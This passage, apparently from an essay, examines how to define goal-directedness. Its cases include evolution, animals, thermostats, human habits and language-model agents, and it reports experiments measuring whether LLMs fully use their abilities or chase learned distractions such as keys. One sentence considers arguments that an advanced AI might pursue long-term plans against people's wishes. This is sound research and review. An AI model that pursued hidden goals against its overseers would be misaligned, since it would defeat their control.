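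A goal that is always redefined to match whatever has spread can't be used to predict anything. One could say that selection was maximizing copies of the driver all along, but if a gene that suppresses the driver then spread, one would have to say that selection was maximizing copies of the suppressor. The utility function that rewards Shah's robot for its own twitches has the same problem. Gardner treats each physical gene as a miniature organism with its own agenda. This makes sense of the conflict, but it attributes competing goals to the genes and none to evolution itself.

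### Losses that would pay off later

Suppose that each of two mutations reduces a bacterium's fitness by 10%, but the two together raise it by 20%. A breeder who knew this would keep the bacteria with one mutation and wait for the other, but natural selection removes them. If each mutation occurs once in a million births, each kind of single mutant stays at about 1 in 100,000 of the population. A population of a million then produces a bacterium with both mutations only about once in 50,000 generations, and it may die out by chance before it spreads.

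Populations can cross such a "fitness valley" by luck, but the later gain doesn't help them cross it. The first double mutant would take just as long to appear if having both mutations were useless.

Evolution could have a goal despite this short-sightedness, since a bacterium swimming towards food is short-sighted too. The valley is evidence against evolution having a goal only if having a goal requires far-sightedness. The driver is stronger evidence, because it lowers fitness immediately and in every generation.

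### Does a better theory remove the goal?

Shah points out in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that biologists can predict how long evolutionary changes will take, which they could not do if they modelled evolution only as optimizing reproductive fitness. A bacterial variant with a 10% advantage takes about 48 generations to go from 1% to half the population, while one with a 1% advantage takes about 460. "Selection maximizes fitness" describes both cases equally well, so biologists could not use it alone to calculate either number. Shah suggests that people may call something intelligent because they don't know how it achieves its results, and that evolution stopped seeming to need intelligence once they understood how it works.

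Dennett argued, using Martians who could predict people from physics alone, that a more precise theory does not by itself remove a goal. The goal is at worst redundant if it leads to the same prediction as the mechanical theory, but it is a mistake if the two conflict and the mechanical theory is right. For the bacteria, "selection maximizes fitness" is redundant, because the equation gives the same result and the timing as well. For the driver, it is a mistake, because it conflicts with the mechanical theory's correct prediction.

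Gardner argues that biologists benefit from attributing goals to organisms. People are good at solving problems about agents with goals, so thinking this way helps biologists notice effects that they might miss if they thought only about gene frequencies. His defence does not make these attributions literally true. He compares them to other convenient fictions in science, such as treating the size of a rabbit population as a complex number.

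### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

Okasha's book distinguishes between treating organisms as agents and treating selection as one. A biologist treats an organism as an agent when she says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from animals that would eat it. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit 2021) gives popular descriptions of "mother nature" choosing the best traits as an example of treating selection as an agent. According to Wilson, Okasha thinks that treating organisms as agents is often justified, but that treating selection as an agent often leads to confusion.

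For Okasha, the justification depends on unity of purpose, where an organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. The fly with the driving X chromosome partly lacks this unity. So does an ant infected with a certain liver fluke, which makes the ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The ant's foraging serves its own survival and reproduction, but the climb serves the fluke's. A biologist who assumed that all the ant's behavior served the ant would not understand the climb.

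Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees and that even people tolerate much conflict among their aims. In some plants, genes in the mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy, cause male sterility. Okasha would call the sterility a goal of those genes, but Wilson says the plant could equally be described as tolerating it. But the gene-based description explains more. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen, so these genes lose nothing when the plant stops making pollen.

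Treating an organism as an agent in this way doesn't show that it has a goal in the sense that a falcon does. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and an evolutionary biologist may say that the bees eating the eggs want the queen's offspring to survive instead. The "goal" here is the behaviour's evolutionary function, and Okasha does not think that the bee wants anything.

### What definitions must say about evolution

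Definitions based on plasticity and persistence have to count a population as goal-directed if it is moving towards one variant under steady conditions. Flint can accept this, since he also counts trees and balls. It is more awkward for Nagel, who, Suppes reports, thought it a mistake to see any kind of agency in natural selection. Nagel would need his orthogonality condition to exclude the population, and that condition did not work reliably even for the marble.

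If a system has a goal to the extent that the intentional stance helps to predict it, then whether evolution has one depends on what we compare that stance with. Assuming that evolution maximizes fitness gives better predictions than we could make knowing nothing, but worse ones than population genetics gives. MEG can't be calculated until someone decides what evolution's decisions and options are. If the modeller chooses the movements of individual animals as the decisions, the score measures the animals' goal-directedness, not evolution's.

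Mechanistic definitions differ on whether evolution is goal-directed. Those that require a program, a representation of the goal, or a comparison of plans before acting exclude it. But a definition that only requires a system to generate alternatives and keep the better ones would include it, because mutation generates variants and selection keeps some of them. To exclude evolution, such a definition has to distinguish between evaluating a move before making it, as a chess engine does, and trying out a variant in a living organism.

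Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat is not an agent but that the thermostat together with its design process is. By the same reasoning, an insect with a fixed reflex would not be an agent by itself, but the insect together with natural selection would be, because selection would have produced a different reflex if the current one had had different effects. This surprising result is hard for biologists to accept, since it reverses the standard view of the simplest animals.

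Counting a population as temporarily heading towards some state is much less of a problem. It conflicts with the wording of the orthodox view, but it doesn't revive the theory that Pittendrigh and Mayr opposed, because the population's direction changes whenever conditions do and need not lead to anything more complex. The claim that evolution aims at fitness is much harder to defend, because the driver spreads while fitness falls.

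## Can a system have a goal that it never reaches?

A salmon may swim for weeks towards the stream where it hatched and find it dry. Most people would say that the salmon still had the goal of reaching the stream. Accounts like Braithwaite's attribute a goal to a system that reaches an outcome by several routes and despite disturbances. This salmon never arrives, so it is hard to justify attributing the goal to it on such an account. An observer could point to other salmon that got home, but that reply doesn't work for a system that always fails to reach the outcome.

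In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described a machine that can fail to reach its goal. It steers towards a moving light, guided by the light's direction and brightness. If it overshoots badly, the light turns it back more strongly, so it overshoots further on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses. They compared it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to drink from a glass. The patient's hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears his mouth, and the water spills.

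A small calculation shows how little separates this machine from a successful one. Suppose that each correction is k times the current error, so that

new error = (1 − k) × old error.

If k is 1.5, each correction moves the error to the other side but halves it, and the machine homes in on the light. If k is 2.2, each correction makes the error 20% larger, so after ten corrections it is about six times its original size. Both machines detect the same light and follow the same rule, so it would be odd to say that only one of them is aiming at it.

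Rosenblueth and his co-authors could count both as purposeful, because they called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", whether or not the goal is attained. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague. They also held that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some point, which is hard to reconcile with a chemist's search for an element that does not exist.

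Defenders of such accounts can also relax the requirement of success and, as Bedau notes, ask only that a system approach its goal or oscillate around it. But he objects that we may then attribute the wrong goal to a defective system. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads three degrees too low. When its owner sets it to 20 degrees, it keeps the room at 23 and restores 23 after every disturbance. If we judge only by where the temperature settles, the thermostat's goal is 23 degrees, even though it compares every reading with 20.

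### Scheffler's cat

The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also the goal of catching a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. When a system succeeds, the outcome at least suggests what its goal was, but when the cat catches nothing, there is no outcome to suggest that it was after a mouse rather than a bird.

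Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024) gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents are asleep. He may want milk, a cuddle or somebody to play with, and his parents can't find out which. Someone who thinks that goals consist in patterns of behaviour has a worse problem. If the baby's behaviour fits all three goals equally well, then on this view there is no fact about which one he has.

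Nagel and Braithwaite wanted to explain goals without relying on intentions, in terms that would also apply to a guided missile, so they could not give the obvious answer that the baby's or the cat's intention settles the matter. The philosopher Fred Adams suggested that an internal representation could determine the goal instead. In a thermostat, the dial's position might represent the target temperature even if the room never reaches it. This account gives the right answer for the thermostat with the faulty sensor. Tugby doubts that a device with nothing like a mind can literally represent anything, and he suspects that representation may itself have to be explained in terms of purposes.

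### What would the cat do if a mouse appeared?

A behavioural account can also be counterfactual, defining the goal by what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. On this proposal, the cat's crouching is aimed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that came out of the hole, adjusting its movements as necessary.

Tugby argues that this analysis has the same problems as later attempts to define dispositions, which are properties such as fragility. A fragile cup would break if someone dropped it, and it is fragile even if nobody ever does. Philosophers tried to define dispositions by such conditional statements and found three kinds of counterexample, each of which has a counterpart for goals.

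| What goes wrong | Example with a disposition | Example with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The test removes the property | A wire is live, but a device cuts the power whenever a conductor touches it | A cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would distract it with salmon if one appeared |
| Something outside blocks the result | Uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods absorb the radiation | A bird hunts to kill, but its prey casts shadows that confuse it |
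| The result occurs without the property | A foam dish is not fragile, but someone who hates the noise it makes when struck would tear it apart | A cat is waiting for a mouse, but would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared |

Critics of Nagel had found several of these cases before the debate about dispositions began. Lowell Nissen described someone who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses, wounding its victims without killing them. The bird's actual and hypothetical behavior both suggest that it aims to wound.

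The philosopher David Lewis proposed adding a condition to definitions of dispositions, that the thing keeps the relevant internal properties for long enough. For example, if a mouse appeared and the cat's psychology stayed the same for a few seconds, the cat would catch the mouse. This condition also helps with the salmon case, but not with the bird, whose internal properties never change, or with the cream.

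Andrew Woodfield considered adding the condition that there are no obstacles. Nobody could list every possible obstacle, and defining an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome makes the analysis trivial. It would then amount to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, which is true of any cat and any outcome. Requiring "ideal" conditions has a similar flaw, because one must already know the cat's goal to judge which conditions are ideal for it.

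David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's more recent proposal about dispositions requires only that the result would occur in a suitable proportion of cases. Applied to goals, this would handle the example of the owner's salmon, since mice rarely appear just as someone is serving fish. But a cat would go for cream in nearly every case, so cream would still count as the goal of its crouching.

Asking what would make the cat stop crouching may help identify its goal. If the smell of mice disappeared from the hole, a cat waiting for a mouse would eventually leave, whereas removing all the cream from the house would make no difference. This difference favours the mouse over the cream, and we can describe it without mentioning goals or intentions. The approach resembles Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. It has exceptions, since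 a cat with a blocked nose might stay, but it at least concerns what controls the crouching rather than what the cat would do next.

### Goals as irreducible powers

Tugby thinks the failed repairs to counterfactual analyses justify trying the approach that many philosophers adopted for dispositions, which is to treat them as real properties, or powers, that cannot be reduced to conditional statements. Salt that nobody ever puts in water is still soluble, and it would dissolve *because* it is soluble. Similarly, the cat would pounce because it has the goal of catching a mouse. Tugby does not claim to have proved that no counterfactual analysis can work.

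On this view, a system is goal-directed if it has a power that it can exercise from different starting points and despite obstacles. An electron's charge is also directed towards certain effects, but it lacks this flexibility. A system can therefore have a goal that it never reaches, since powers often go unexercised. A homing missile that never leaves storage still has the power to seek a target, and Ehring's bird can have the power to kill even if something always interferes.

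*Teleology* asks Nagel's side what makes the counterfactuals true, if not the goal itself. For a missile, the natural answer is its wiring, which an engineer can describe without mentioning goals. Tugby accepts that the powers of complex systems may depend on simpler powers, but denies that this makes them reducible to those simpler powers. The disagreement is then about metaphysics, and the two sides could agree on everything the missile will do.

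Appealing to powers also leaves much of Scheffler's difficulty unsolved. A healthy cat simultaneously has the power to catch mice, to catch birds and to drink cream. Tugby discusses a similar case, a doctor who is physically capable of both healing and murder, and replies that only her power to heal is operative, because she is benevolent. Something about the cat's present state must likewise make one of its powers operative, and that state then determines the cat's goal.

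Impossible goals are even harder to account for. In Ehring's example, Smith is trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Smith seems to have a goal, but nobody has the power to achieve it. Tugby acknowledges that a theory based on powers may not cover every such case.

### Scoring a system that does badly

A numerical measure can reflect partial success. MEG does this by comparing a system with models at every level of performance, from the worst possible to the best. The table shows MEG for mice that head for the cheese with different probabilities. Its last column adds a sign, using a method that MacDermott and colleagues suggest but do not adopt.

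| Probability of heading for the cheese | MEG | Signed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

A mouse that reaches the cheese only 60% of the time still gets a tiny positive score. A mouse that never reaches it gets the maximum score because one of the models always moves away from the cheese, and this model predicts the mouse's behavior perfectly.

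The result also follows from the proof by MacDermott and colleagues that rescaling a utility function leaves the score unchanged, because the proof allows negative multipliers. Multiplying the utilities by −1 turns the goal of getting the cheese into the goal of avoiding it, so the two goals must receive the same score. The signed version makes the score negative whenever the system does worse than random choice, so it is better for identifying *which* outcome a system pursues.

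Neither version distinguishes a system that tries and fails to reach an outcome from one that avoids it. A mouse that wants cheese might have crossed tubes fitted to its nostrils, so that a smell from the left reaches it from the right. It would always turn the wrong way, and its signed score for getting the cheese would be −0.69, the same as that of a mouse that hates cheese. The overshooting machine would also get a negative score for hitting the light if random steering would hit the light more often.

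MEG is always 0 for an outcome that a system can't influence, so the salmon scores 0 for seeking its stream in a model where the stream has dried up. An experimenter could calculate the score in a model where the stream still flows, but this brings back the question of which imaginary circumstances count.

### Separating ability from effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

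(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the system fully uses its abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. A system can therefore score 1 on a task it often fails.

This separates the two mice that always miss, if an experimenter can find out which side each mouse thinks the cheese is on. Getting the cheese counts as +1 and missing it as −1, so random choice averages 0. The mouse with crossed tubes always names the wrong side. Acting fully on its answers would earn −1, which is what it gets, so it scores (−1 − 0) / (−1 − 0) = 1. The mouse that hates cheese names the right side. Acting fully on its answers would earn +1, but it gets −1, so it scores (−1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = −1. The calculation takes each mouse's answers at face value, much as Everitt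 and colleagues do when they estimate a model's abilities from its errors on smaller tasks.

Language models received simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block this is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 readings reduces it to 0.2 cm.

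To estimate a model's ability, the experimenters asked it only to find the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the larger task. Each simulation added errors of this size to the true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If the simulated towers averaged 17 cm and the model's towers averaged 16.5 cm, the model would score (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

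Three further tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model was given the heights and only had to state its answer. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while random actions replaced 20% of its own and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. In the third, it also had to measure the blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

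Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor tower without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block in the experiment.

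The score differed from success at the task. No model built the equal towers perfectly under interruptions, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on that task because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build a specified arrangement, but they did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower. The method is of more lasting interest than the ranking because all of these models have since been superseded.

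Long conversations can also make language models perform worse. To check for this, the experimenters led the Gemini models through the smaller tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organize the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain their poor performance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

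The method assumes that a model uses its ability more fully on small tasks than on large ones. If it also underuses its ability on the small ones, the experimenters underestimate that ability and its score is too high. A low score is also ambiguous, because developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and it may put that aim ahead of building the tower. Everitt and colleagues accept this and say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

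### Mistaken maps and distracting keys

A system may also fail because it misperceives its situation, like the mouse with crossed tubes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures inside a model. They gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes. The model always chose a best move on open floors, but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes.

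Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, but it often missed walls and tended to blur the positions of the model and the goal over neighbouring squares. For each move, they checked whether it was optimal on the real map and whether it was optimal on the reconstructed map.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, though in the densest mazes the figure was only 37.4%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

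This evidence is suggestive but limited. A wrong move can fit a faulty map by accident, and the more often that happens, the less the 57.9% means. Overall, the reconstructed map accounted for fewer of the model's moves than the real map, 82.5% against about 87%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the probe to pick a single position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed maps accounted for more moves than the real one, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

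Being able to read a map from the model's activity also doesn't prove that the model uses the map to navigate. The experimenters replaced parts of this activity with activity from a maze where the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity at every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing activity in single layers at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect.

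Another experiment suggests a different cause of failure. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal, it took the key in 67.3% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with its instructions. The model might have a second goal of collecting keys, or only a habit of moving towards them. Dickinson's experiments with rats suggest a way to find out. If the model kept collecting keys after learning that each one would lower its score, its behaviour would look more like a habit than the pursuit of a goal.

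## Are people with inconsistent aims goal-directed?

A woman sets her alarm for six so she can run before work. When it rings, she turns it off and goes back to sleep, and that evening she sets it for six again. Like the language model that picked up keys it did not need, she acts against her own aim. But our idea of having a goal comes from people like her, so a definition under which she has no goals is probably wrong.

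Many definitions nevertheless assume a consistency that people lack. Ngo, for instance, counts coherence among six traits that make a system more goal-directed.

### A cycle of preferences

Suppose a man prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to cherries, and cherries to an apple, and will pay 10p to swap any fruit for one he prefers. He starts with cherries and pays 10p to swap them for a banana, 10p to swap the banana for an apple, and 10p to swap the apple for cherries. He now has cherries again and is 30p poorer.

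No utility function over the three fruits fits these preferences. It would need

u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherries) > u(apple),

and no number is greater than itself. As with Ngo's traveller, one could say that he simply enjoys swapping, but suppose he cares only about the fruit.

Surprisingly, MEG gives this man a score of 0 if somebody offers him each of the three pairs equally often, free of charge, and he always takes the fruit he prefers. He ends up with each fruit a third of the time, as would someone who chose by tossing a coin. He therefore does exactly as well as chance, whatever utilities we assign to the fruits.

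A ranking of apple, banana, cherries predicts two of his three choices. But if the fruits are equally spaced in value, a model that picks the higher of two neighbouring fruits with probability 0.6 gives a probability of only 0.31 to his choice of cherries over an apple. The average log probability it gives his three choices is −0.73, worse than the coin's −0.69.

Yet anyone who knows his preferences can predict every choice he makes. If utilities could depend on which pair is on offer, he would get the maximum score of 0.69, but that is Shah's construction again. What he does after a single choice is better evidence that he has goals. If he has picked the apple over the banana and the apple is on a high shelf, he will fetch a chair. He is as persistent as a falcon, although no ranking of the fruits fits all his choices.

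### Four descriptions of the woman with the alarm

| Description | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| She has no single goal, so she is only weakly goal-directed | Goals give little help in predicting what she does |
| She has several goals, in different parts of her or at different times | In the evening she will make the alarm harder to turn off, and in the morning she will look for the easiest way to silence it |
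| She has one goal, running, and makes mistakes | She will correct the mistake once she notices it |
| Running is an ideal that her behaviour only approximates | She will regret sleeping in and welcome help with getting up |

The first description is a poor predictor of her behavior. Someone who knows she wants to run can predict that she will set the alarm, put out her shoes and replace a flat battery.

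Where she puts the alarm clock helps us decide whether she has several goals or has one goal and makes mistakes. If she failed to foresee how tired she would be, a few mornings should teach her. If she puts the clock on the far side of the room, she has foreseen her tiredness and is planning against what she will want at six. If she then walks across the room, turns it off and goes back to bed, it is hard to call that a mistake.

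Every description except the first can be made to fit anything. If each movement may have its own goal, a tremor could count as pursuing a rapid series of goals. If any failure may be a mistake, a woman who never runs could want to run and always choose wrongly, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that always takes the worst action. The description in terms of ideals is the most permissive, since a rock could have the ideal of flying and approximate it very badly. To exclude the rock, a definition must require the ideal to affect something, such as what the woman regrets or which offers of help she accepts.

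Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, give a practical reason to account for both mistakes and ideals. They want machines to help people pursue the goals and ideals those people most value, rather than the ones they appear to be acting towards. A machine could not do this if it took every failure as evidence that the person never wanted to succeed.

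### A price for changing goals

The description with several goals needs a limit on how often a goal can change. Orseau and colleagues provide one in their comparison of agents with devices. Citing an observation by the psychologist Chris Baker and his colleagues that people often change goals partway, they added an agent that switches goals at step t with probability 1/(t+1) and otherwise keeps its current goal. The probability is 1/2 at the first step and 1/100 at the 99th. The chance of never switching in T steps is

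1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T+1) = 1/(T+1).

Allowing for switches therefore adds little to the negative log probability of a single-minded agent's path. Over 20 steps, it adds log 21, or about 3.0.

They tried this on a path where the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one.

| Description of the path | Cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Agent that may switch goals | 30.3 |
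| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent with one goal | 92.1 |

The agent with one goal can make random wrong moves, so its score shows how poorly "one goal pursued with mistakes" describes this path. The odds favor the agent that may switch goals over the device by about 700 trillion to 1.

Aimless wandering does not count as purposeful under this model, because each switch of goal adds a penalty of log(t+1), plus log 4 for the choice among four balloons. If an explanation of 20 moves used a new goal for every move, the switches alone would add 45.4 + 27.7 = 73.1. Explaining the same moves as pure chance gives a total penalty of 27.7.

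The formula suits someone who changes her mind occasionally better than someone who alternates. If each evening and each morning counts as a step, the woman switches at nearly every step, whereas the model implies about seven switches in 2,000 steps. In a better model, her goal would depend on the time of day. That model would still be more than a list of responses, because it predicts that she will find a way to silence an alarm she has never used before.

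### Inferring a goal from a bad plan

Random wrong moves are a poor model of human error, since people often fail by not thinking far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore put the limits into the planning. Their agent looks ahead until it has examined a certain number of possible situations, which varies at random and averages 38 with their usual settings. It then carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again when this runs out or something unexpected happens. While planning, it picks the next situation s to examine with a probability proportional to

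exp(−f(s)/γ).

Here f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus the estimated distance from there to the goal, and a higher γ makes the search more random. If one situation looks one step better than another, the agent favours it by 2.7 to 1 when γ is 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 when γ is 0.1.

To infer an agent's goal, a program keeps many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After every move, it extends the plans where necessary and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move. In one maze, each key opens one door and the agent wants one of three gems. The agent's plan fails because it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a short-sighted planner with that goal would behave this way.

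Eight people also judged the agent's goal on ten paths, in six of which the agent failed or took a roundabout route. The program's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgement, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that assumes the agent knows the best policy and sometimes slips at random. When the agent went back for a key that it needed for the blue gem, the standard method kept giving the yellow gem a higher probability, because it treats undoing a step as a fairly likely slip.

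The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of a path.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi carrying a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% |
| Stacking blocks to spell a word | 5 | 91% | 56% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% |

This comparison overstates the limited planner's advantage. The standard method did no better than guessing in two of the tasks, largely because its calculations had not converged. A version that received the paths in advance, which made the calculation easier, scored 86%, 80%, 96% and 100%. The closer match with human judgement is stronger evidence for the model, though the sample was only eight people.

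NeurIPS's meta-review of the paper (2020) raised concern that the method assumes knowledge of how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that an observer must make some such assumption. A wrong one can greatly reduce accuracy, which fell from 87% to 43% when the agent stacking blocks used a cruder estimate of distance than the program assumed. The program did better with five human volunteers, identifying their goals 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks.

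The model explains how someone can fail to get what she wants, but not how she can want incompatible things, since each hypothesis contains a single final goal.

### Actions and habits

The woman's hand may reach the alarm before she has thought about running or sleep. Psychologists would then call the movement a habit. *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference* (Solway and Botvinick, 2012) defines goal-directed decisions as those based on predictions of an action's outcome and its value. A habit is a link between a situation and a response, strengthened by past rewards. According to *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, lecture slides by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, the link exists because the response once brought a reward.

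Outcome devaluation, Dickinson's test with a spoiled reward, distinguishes the two. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then created an aversion to one of the foods by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. One group received the injections with the food from the lever, and a control group received them with the other food.

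Finally, the rats could press the lever, but no food came. With food, even rats that pressed from habit could have learned from each unpleasant mouthful to stop. Rats with an aversion to the food from the lever pressed less than the control group. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone did not explain the difference. The rats must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food.

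A rat can also fail this test for one action and pass it for another. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Some rats received lithium chloride, which causes nausea, immediately afterwards. Others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar solution. The next day, the rats that had received it immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often.

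In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues conclude that this action, which is further from the reward, depends on the value the rat has experienced. Until the rat tastes the sugar again, it keeps taking the first step towards something it partly avoids. Persisting with an action therefore does not always show that it is a habit, because the animal may not yet have learned that the outcome has lost its value.

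### Does longer training turn actions into habits?

Adams later found that rats became less sensitive to a spoiled reward after extended training. Dickinson argued in 1985 that this happens because a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences how changes in its pressing affect the reward, not because of the amount of training itself. The same movement can therefore be an action or a habit, depending on the training. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes that some later animal experiments did not reproduce the effect.

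In people, the effect has been hard to find. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. Volunteers with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. Sanne de Wit and her colleagues could not reproduce this result, and their paper *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failures to induce habits. Two other teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, found no effect of longer training. Both noticed that most of their volunteers barely changed their behaviour, and suggested that one day of training had already produced habits.

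In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that many volunteers still wanted the snack, because they could save what they won for later. The experimenters therefore had 107 students press keys for pictures of gold and diamonds, which were worth money, and then told them that one of the two would now cost them money.

Longer training again did not produce habits. Most of the students, 71 of the 107, greatly reduced their pressing for the item that now lost them money. The share was 56% after one day of training and 77% after three, the reverse of what the theory of habits predicts. Students who still rated the item as relatively pleasant tended to change their behaviour less, with a correlation of 0.32. The data from Pool's and Gera's teams showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest,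 so misunderstanding or a lingering desire for the reward probably explains only some of the persistence.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure with the other standard test, in which pressing now prevents the reward. People may form habits but suppress them when they have time to think, so these failures do not show that people lack habits. Robert Hardwick and his colleagues found that longer training made people repeat old responses after the instructions changed, but only when they had to answer quickly.

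Time pressure reveals habits better in some tests than in others. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same six days of training. One group then had to swap some of the responses they had learned. They often gave the old response when they had less than half a second to prepare, and did so about 28 percentage points less often when they had over a second. The other group had to stop responding for an outcome that had lost its value. Their unwanted responses rose slightly with more time. Everyone had the same amount of training, so the study could not test whether more training produces stronger habits.

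### Does inconsistency count against having goals?

An early flight would help show whether the woman's response to the alarm is a habit. If she turns the alarm off before she is properly awake, even when she has a plane to catch, habit is a good explanation. If she turns it off only on days when she had planned to run, she is responding to what she would be getting up for, and on those mornings she prefers sleep to running. Her evening and morning goals conflict, but we can use each to predict what she will do at that time.

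Inconsistent behaviour is evidence that a system has no single goal governing everything it does, but the system may still have goals. It would be evidence that the system has no goals only if no goal helped to predict its behaviour even for a short time. Consistent behaviour doesn't show that a system has a goal either. When the food that a lever delivers is spoiled, a rat that keeps pressing at the same rate behaves more consistently than one that stops, but only the rat that stops was pressing in a goal-directed way.

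Inconsistency limits how far ahead a goal can guide behaviour. The woman can reliably get her shoes ready for the morning, but she is unlikely to complete a year of training that depends on getting up at six. Arguments that an advanced AI would pursue long-term plans against people's wishes work only if the AI has a goal that lasts as long as the plan, which is a stronger condition than having goals.

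## How did four candidate definitions fare in the 2021 review?

Coherence is also one of six traits Ngo used to characterize goal-directedness in 2020. The 2021 literature review applied its five tests to his account and to three others: Dennett's intentional stance, a version of the stance based on utility functions, and a formula by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents.

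| Test | Intentional stance | Utility-function version | Ngo's six traits | Kosoy's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Fails | Passes, but leaves "simple" undefined | Promising, but hard to evaluate | A goal is a utility function plus a prior |
| Explainability | Passes | Unchanged | Passes | Doubtful |
| Generalization | Passes | Unchanged | Passes, for competent systems | Passes |
| Far-sightedness | Not addressed | Unchanged | Passes | Not addressed |
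| Competence | Passes | Unchanged | Passes | Passes |

The reviewers treated the second definition as a repair to the first, so they did not go through all five tests again.

### The intentional stance

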